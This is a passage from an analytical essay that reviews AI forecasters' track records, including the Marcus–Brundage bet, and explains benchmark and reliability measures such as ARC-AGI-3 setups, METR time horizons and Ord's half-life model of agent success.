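Marcus described a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. A program that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules beat the best deep-learning entry 3 to 1. He argued that trustworthy AI would need both methods.

He gave no date and hedged with words like "may" and "perhaps", so he made no firm prediction. But anyone who took the title literally was badly wrong about the next few years. GPT-4 came out twelve months later and got an A on Caplan's exam.

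Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. This narrower claim has held up better. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason step by step and connected them to other software. Several of the AI proofs of 2026 have versions that the program Lean can check by formal rules, which is close to the combination Marcus recommended. The claim is also hard to refute, because only building AGI by scaling alone would disprove it, and the leading companies now use other methods too.

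In 2025 many people thought Marcus had been proved right. That year he wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* that language models "are not the way". After GPT-5 disappointed users in August, Fortune's business editor reported in *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) that the backlash was validating him. Thirteen months after the launch, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that the mathematician Terence Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They objected to AI companies' behavior but also stated that language models could now solve major open problems in many fields. One disappointing launch was poor evidence about the next year's models, just as Cruise's collapse was poor evidence about Waymo.

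### Marcus's predictions for 2025 and 2026

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus sorted his forecasts by confidence. A year later, he wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones had come true. He gave no percentages, but if "high confidence" means 90%, his Brier score on those 17 is 0.057 and his calibration is very good.

Most of Marcus's 17 predictions for 2025 were safe, however. Ten contain the word "continue", including the predictions that copyright lawsuits would go on and that models would keep making things up. Someone who expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have scored about as well. Two were riskier. Marcus said that AGI would not arrive in 2025, although Musk had suggested it would, and that AI agents would get endless hype but stay unreliable.

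His score also leaves out his eight medium- and low-confidence predictions, which were generally riskier. One was that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025.

In his review of earlier years, Marcus counts a bolder prediction as a success. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, he predicted that deaths linked to chatbots would begin, and he considers a death in 2023 the first. He also admits that AI-generated misinformation had done less damage than he feared.

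Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that household robots would be mostly demonstrations in 2026, and that AI would become an issue in that year's US midterm elections. All three look right so far. He also doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with him about AGI, but Musk did so for much of 2026.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's most detailed forecast is a bet he made on December 30, 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 divided by 22,000), while Marcus needs only 9%, so the odds suggest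 that Brundage was very confident but are little evidence of what Marcus believed.

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if nobody has built a product for it. The judges may allow some tailoring, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

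In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The table shows whether each one meets the bet's standard of feasibility. For video games, the best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a test of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

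| Task | Position in early December 2026 | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Models can process video and answer questions about a plot, but their sense of humor is harder to test | Probably |
| Answer questions about new novels, including what the text only implies | Models can take in a whole novel at once | Probably |
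| Write obituaries as good as those in The New York Times, with no invented facts | Possible if a second step checks each fact against a source | Probably |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup, but those games are small | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Software can look up every case that a brief cites | Probably |
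| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Models write long programs, but bugs are still common | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | No accepted example | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | No accepted example | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics | Arguable |
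| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | AI companies now publish computer-checkable versions of long new proofs | Probably |

By this count AI can probably do five of the tasks, and generous judges might add two more. A strict judge who takes words like "reliably" and "without hallucinating" to mean almost never failing might accept only the last task, and even that requires the AI to convert proofs from 20 papers and get all 20 right. Marcus's figure of "approximately zero" is close to the strict count, but the bet is about what is feasible, and by that standard his figure is much too low.

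Gary Marcus will still probably win his bet with Miles Brundage. AI can fail only two of the tasks if Brundage is to win, so if it fails the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks, it must complete all the others, including writing bug-free code. Early on, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83% chance. On related questions, forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs.

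### Nobel-level science and Eric Schmidt's mathematicians

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. His co-founder Jack Clark predicted late 2026 or early 2027. In early 2025, Marcus, in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, called this "absurd beyond words". He argued that Nobel-level science is much harder than driving, which engineers had not fully automated, and that AI still could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles. He highly doubted that AI would do such work on its own in the next few years.

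Marcus based his doubts about AI on product failures, and within two years his doubts about mathematics had proved wrong. AI solved some of the field's most famous problems in the same autumn that Waymo's cars were driving into closed construction zones. How difficult people find a task was a poor guide to how soon machines would master it. Marcus can still defend his doubts about chemistry and medicine. Amodei's forecast also covered biology and writing, so success in mathematics alone doesn't make it correct.

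In April 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made two forecasts for the following year. He expected AI to replace the vast majority of programmers, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. That did not happen, although AI now writes much of their code. He also expected AI to match the best graduate students in mathematics, which Marcus dismissed. By September 2026, AI could do considerably more than that, so Schmidt's mathematics forecast was early by five months at most, and Marcus was wrong to dismiss it.

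In October 2026 OpenAI released results from an unreleased model that filled 372 papers, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Gary Marcus objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor how often the model failed, so outsiders could not tell whether the success would carry over to other work. The objection is fair, because a model that fails 99 times and succeeds once is still very useful when a program can check every proof, but few jobs have a checker like that.

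### Brooks's "next big thing"

In his 2018 table, Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he thought researchers had already published papers on it. He counts this as correct because, in his view, language models became the next big thing in 2023 and the key paper, on the transformer, had appeared in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models.

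He is grading himself generously. A transformer is a deep neural network, so language models are deep learning's greatest success and can hardly be its successor. As worded in 2018, the prediction remains open until the end of 2027. It was also so vague that almost any method popularized in the five years it covered would have seemed to fit.

Brooks also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. That forecast could come true even though the stories would have been wrong.

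Brooks's forecast for chatbots was too pessimistic. He expected a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns to reach customers no earlier than 2025. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, about two years before that. It kept no information between conversations until OpenAI added a memory feature in 2024, so if long-term context requires such memory, Brooks was off by less than a year.

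In 2025 Brooks added a prediction about language models for the ten years to 2036. He expects developers to surround the models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", most of which nobody has invented yet. He also thinks sensible uses will depend on models that can explain which data led to which output. Neither part has a threshold for counting as correct, so even in 2036 it may be hard to say whether he was right.

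### False answers

The skeptical claim with the best record is that language models would stay unreliable. Marcus made this claim about GPT-2 and has repeated it about each generation since. Every model so far has sometimes produced confident-sounding falsehoods.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures part of this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

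These rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while the one with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers and declines 38 times. A user can trust the second model's answers much more, even though both models get the same number right.

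The large spread suggests that confident false answers depend heavily on how a company trains its model. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains by guessing. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average. Developers can choose which behavior to reward, and some users may prefer a model that always tries to answer.

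Marcus was therefore right that false answers would persist. His explanation has held up less well. He has often blamed false answers on limits inherent in language models, as he did in 2025 for a different kind of error, failures to combine the parts of a picture correctly. A limit that every language model shares should not produce rates as far apart as 4% and 59%. But training a model to say "I don't know" is easier than training it to give the right answer, so a low rate doesn't mean that Argon can answer more questions correctly.

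### Freelance work

AI systems described as "unreliable" can differ widely in performance. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's, and the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores on the same benchmark of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

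Marcus correctly predicted that agents would be unreliable in 2025, and even Fable still falls short on nearly 59% of the projects. But agents were not years away from doing much freelance work, as some inferred from the 2.5% score, since the best score rose to 41.3% in 13 months. "Unreliable" describes an agent that succeeds on 2.5% of projects, one that succeeds on 41.3%, and arguably one that succeeds on 90%, though an employer would plan differently for each. To be useful as a forecast, the claim needs a number and a date, such as "no agent will pass half of these projects before 2028".

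The index doesn't show whether an agent would succeed on the same project every time, which matters most when nobody checks the work.

### Profits, share prices and productivity

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He expected that companies using similar methods and data would have no lasting technical lead, would cut prices, and would struggle to make a profit. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that all of this has happened. He says that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have never shown a profit, except in one quarter when Anthropic benefited from heavy subsidies from Musk.

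In the same November post, he reported that shares had fallen over six months by 29% for the chipmaker Nvidia, 35% for Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. He added that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since September 2025, when he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble".

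Marcus was right about Oracle but much too early about the industry. He admits that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". In 2024 he wasn't sure that OpenAI could raise another large round of funding, but it did, at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He now thinks Anthropic would be lucky to get a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it goes public, down from the $2 trillion it had hoped for, but even $1.5 trillion is about ten times OpenAI's valuation in 2024. He also attributes the latest fall partly to a change of chief executive at Nvidia and to the midterm elections, which weren't part of his original argument.

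Some other economic skeptics have done worse. In November 2024 the technology critic Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", according to Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Meta's revenue then grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026. The company is clearly not dying, though its operating profit grew only 10% in that half-year, which fits the skeptics' complaint that AI is expensive.

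Productivity figures support the skeptical claim that AI had not yet transformed the US economy. Marcus cites a Bloomberg report from August 2026 on the San Francisco Fed's new estimates of total-factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. The results were "not pretty" and compared badly with the dot-com years. An AI boom can hold this measure down at first, since spending on data centers adds to capital before it adds much to output. The figures are still good evidence for the claim, but they are evidence about deployment and show little about what the best models can do.

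### What Musk and Altman predicted

In May 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In April 2024 Musk brought the date forward, guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", and that all AI together would exceed all humans in five years. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he offered Musk another bet, which an investor proposed raising to $10 million. Musk did not respond.

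The forecast for the end of 2025 failed, since the best agent two months earlier could match professionals on only 2.5% of freelance projects. If "probably" means 70%, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.49. According to 松涛 (2026), in *马斯克语出惊人，自爆多次精神错乱*, Musk predicted in 2026 interviews that AGI would arrive that year and that AI would exceed all of humanity in about 2031. At the end of August he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

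Musk predicted a wait of 20 months in 2024 and 16 months in 2026, so his predicted date moved back almost as fast as time passed. He made the same mistake with Tesla. But AI has improved much faster than Tesla's software did, and his most cautious date, 2029, could still be right, in which case Wadhwa and Marcus might have lost their $500,000.

In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that computers that can think, read legal documents and give medical advice were only a few years away. Marcus answered "Maybe, but maybe not" and compared the promise to IBM's Watson. Within about two years, chatbots were reading contracts and answering medical questions for millions of people. They sometimes made mistakes, and whether they think is still in dispute.

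Altman did worse when he described his own new product. In August 2025, according to Marcus, he said that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. The freelance results two months later show that this was far off. In September 2026 he made a statement that no outcome could prove wrong. He said that a year earlier he had not expected a short-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but that now "I think it may happen".

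In the table, "too early" and "too late" mean the same as they did for self-driving cars.

| Forecaster | Claim | Predicted date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018 | Capable conversational agent in use | No earlier than 2025 | ChatGPT in 2022, with memory from 2024 | Up to 2 too late |
| Altman, 2021 | Computers read legal documents and give medical advice | A few years | Chatbots did both by 2023 | About 0 |
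| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Not achieved | Almost 1 too early so far |
| Amodei, 2024 | AI smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | As early as 2026 | Strongest case is mathematics | Undecided |
| Brundage, 2024 | AI can do eight of the ten tasks | End of 2027 | Five to seven on a generous count | Undecided |
| Marcus, 2024 | No AGI in 2025 | No earlier than 2026 | Correct | 0 |
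| Marcus, 2024 | AI valuations start to fall | 2025 | Broad fall in late 2026 | About 1 too early |
| Schmidt, 2025 | AI matches the best graduate students in mathematics | April 2026 | Achieved by September 2026 | Less than half a year too early |
| Schmidt, 2025 | AI replaces most programmers | April 2026 | Not achieved | At least 8 months too early |

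## Why can a product fail at something AI can already do?

Wrong answers from chatbots were still easy to find in the autumn of 2026, while AI systems were solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Both can be true because most people don't use the best system, and even the best system does badly when someone sets it up poorly.

### What separates customers from the frontier

A product can fail at something AI can already do because some of the best models are not for sale. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed space, containing more than the zero point, into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. According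 to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A mistake by Anthropic's public chatbot that day would have revealed nothing about the internal model. This gap between public and internal models is also the hardest to measure, because companies seldom disclose how their unreleased models do on ordinary tasks.

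Companies also restrict what a model may do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A biologist who gets a refusal from Fable learns very little about what the model knows, because the refusal reflects Anthropic's policy.

Even when the best model is for sale, many customers use a cheaper one. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, but Opus 5.5 succeeds only about half as often as Fable on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

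Older products can be slow to adopt better models. In the 2025 translation evaluation, for example, the popular service ONLINE-B was about 26 points behind the best system in Icelandic. A product can also use a strong model badly. OpenAI advises developers to switch from its older programming interface to one that keeps a model's reasoning from one step to the next. Without that reasoning, an assistant may have to work out a customer's problem again at every step.

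Chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive text in chunks, called tokens. GPT-4, for example, receives that word as "str", "aw" and "berry". Tokens handicap the best systems too, and also make rhymes harder to find, but a model can get around the counting problem by running a line of code.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best measurements of how much the setup matters come from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where players must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored under 1% in March 2026.

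That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the figure for people counts the games they finished, while the AI score also depends on how many actions the player needed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% if scored the same way as the AI.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but it scored only 7.8% on the official test, so OpenAI investigated. The official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much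 text. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already used both settings, so in this case the benchmark understated what customers were getting.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found an even bigger difference. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes the figures for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

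| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available models | March 2026 | Under 1% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup explains some of these failures much better than others. Sol fell 86.7 points short of a perfect score on the standard setup, and the new settings recovered 25 of those points, or 29%. GPT-6 Astra fell 37.3 points short, and the adapted setup recovered all but 0.1. Scores on the standard setup alone rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, so a change of setup can't explain that improvement. The models of March 2026 probably lacked the ability, and a prediction that this would last even a year would have been wrong.

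A model's score also depends on how much it reasons before each move. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted setup, it scored about 98% at both, so the extra effort on the standard setup mostly made up for the lost reasoning.

The test setup may have held back other companies' models as well. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own setup, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The two scores may not come from the same games, and the company was advertising its own product.

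ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats every company's model alike, as The Decoder reported, and comparisons between models do depend on this. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to win without special help. It now publishes results for both setups.

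Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that AI would still need more actions than people even after it could solve the games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

Models took longer to master the previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, which consists of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2*. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%.

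### Performance and competence

In a 2020 paper, Firestone distinguished a system's competence, which is what it knows or is able to do, from its performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. For example, a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone argued that people often compare humans and machines under unequal conditions, and he asked for "species-fair" tests that put the same constraints on both.

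By that standard, the adapted setup is the fairer comparison with people, who could remember what they had just been thinking. But a setup can also help a model too much. In another ARC Prize experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built a maze solver for one game and a program that predicted guards' movements. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

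One reply to Firestone is that users need performance, and this is correct for someone deciding whether to rely on a product. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, it doesn't help that the same model would have given the right one with different settings.

Someone forecasting what AI will do next year needs to know why a product failed, because some causes take much longer to fix than others. OpenAI tripled Sol's score by changing two settings, and changing only the prompt helped GPT-3 with many of Hofstadter's nonsense questions. If the model lacks the ability, the fix may require a new model or method. But people can excuse any failure by saying the model could really do the task, so that claim should count only after someone has made the model succeed under conditions they describe. GPT-6 Astra meets that standard on ARC-AGI-3, while Sol meets it only partly.

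### When a demonstration shows more than a product can deliver

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they see a system succeed once and assume that a product can do the same thing every time. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably is largest for tasks with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, and the task fails if any step fails, the chance of completing *n* steps is *s*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366).

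| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that can book an entire trip 37% of the time is good enough for a video. If a company films five independent attempts, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one without a mistake. Customers who buy the agent after seeing that attempt then find that it usually goes wrong.

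The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate fixes nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 100 steps is about 90%. Small improvements in accuracy or self-correction can therefore suddenly turn a useless product into a good one, which is one reason such changes are hard to forecast from a product's current failures.

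### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured how success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It fits the results to a curve:

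*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is. People often misread it as the time an AI can work alone, but models that complete a task are typically several times faster than people. At its 50% horizon, a model may reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A customer who knows which tasks the model always completes can get a success rate well above 50%.

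### Ord's half-life

An agent that succeeds half the time is unreliable, and many jobs need 99%. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one into the other. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

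*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and the longest task it can do with success rate *p* is

*t* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

At a 99% success rate, the horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) × *h* = 0.0145 × *h*, or about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours can therefore do tasks of only about 9 minutes if it has to succeed 99% of the time, and about 52 seconds at 99.9%. The same arithmetic applies to repeated steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, for example, has a 50% chance of completing 69 in a row.

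Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's early AI results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks, while the model predicts 80% success at 19 minutes. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. They should have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks under the model, but they completed more than 20%.

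In January, Hamilton (2026) tested a version of Ord's model in which the failure rate can change during a task. It replaces *t*/*h* in Ord's first formula with (*t*/*h*)^*k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, who withdrew his model in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

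A falling failure rate improves an agent's prospects on very long tasks but worsens them on short tasks that must be done reliably. The table applies both models to an agent that succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks, with *k* set to 0.6.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | About half a minute |
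| Chance of completing a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The pattern may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, rather than from agents becoming more reliable as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that such a mix produces the same curve even if the failure rate is constant within each task, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the easy ones are left. GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks and always failed at another third, which suggests that the mix is at least part of the explanation.

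Nobody knows which curve is right at a 99% success rate. Hamilton found that the falling-rate model and METR's curve fit the data about equally well and nearly agree for success rates between 20% and 80%. But at 99%, Ord says, the falling-rate model gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord's figure of 9 minutes is best read as an illustration of how sharply the horizon shrinks, and the true figure could well be lower.

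Occasional failures on easy tasks have a large effect on these estimates. In March, METR's curve put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success but only a little over one hour for 80%. When METR (2026) refitted the curve as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled and the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. A model can therefore fail at some small tasks and still complete half of the tasks that take a person a full day.

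### Current horizons, and results on real work

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to measure them. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer tasks for its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

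Assuming a 40-hour work week, GPT-6 Astra would have a 99% success rate on tasks about 35 minutes long under Ord's original formula, but only on tasks about two minutes long under the falling-rate version.

The trend is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human time can differ in difficulty, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

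METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite right answer, which much real work lacks. On November 18, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how well agents do the jobs that the company's researchers give them. The agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A 40-hour horizon implies a success rate between 86% and 95% on a three-hour task, depending on which of the two failure models is right. Some of the agents may not have been running GPT-6 Astra, but a gap this large suggests that METR's horizon doesn't apply to everyday research.

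Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that time horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long when based on METR's chart as the ones OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as the ones Google found. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The true ratios could be smaller, because he had to convert scores from a general index of AI capability into METR's units, and some of the tasks that employees give the agents may be impossible for anyone.

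Naam's figures are also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate. At a constant rate, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks should complete only about 4% of three-hour tasks, because three hours is 15 times as long and 0.8¹⁵ is 0.035, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%. The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

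### Which tasks tolerate errors

An unreliable system is most useful when someone can easily check its answers and try again, as with computer-checked proofs. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Mathematics is close to an ideal case, which helps explain how AI could settle the invariant subspace problem before people could trust it with a company's accounts.

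When a person has to check the AI's work, the benefit depends on how long checking takes. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, and a person needs 20 minutes to check the result and does the work from scratch when it is wrong, the average time is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours. This saves about a third of the time. If checking takes more than 83 minutes, it is quicker to do the task without AI. AI usually saves time on drafting, translation for a reader who knows both languages, and programming with good automatic tests.

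Intermediate checks also help with long tasks. If the agent with 99% success per step stops for a check after every ten steps, and repeats those ten steps once if the check finds an error, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 91%. This works only if the check is accurate and the agent can undo its mistakes, which is possible with a computer program but not with a payment or an email to a customer.

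Driving is among the least forgiving tasks because a car can't take back a collision. Each trip has to go right the first time, and Waymo's safety record shows that this is possible in places where a company has prepared for years. Other work is unforgiving because nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had AI models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, although the newest models came close to METR's standard. It can take years to find out whether a research direction was the right choice, so there is little chance to discard bad answers and try again.

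## How often do promised technologies fail to arrive?

Skeptics also argue from the record of earlier technologies, as Bryan Caplan did when he bet against AI in January 2023.

### Caplan's bet

In December 2022, many of the economist Bryan Caplan's friends were excited about ChatGPT, and his fellow economist Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan expected it to get a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without understanding them. *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* reports that it scored 31 out of 100 on his latest labor economics midterm, where 25 was enough for a D and 60 for an A. On a trade question, it confused being better at a task than someone else with being better at it relative to one's other tasks. Caplan admitted that he had not graded blind. The result reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts show off only AI's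 best output.

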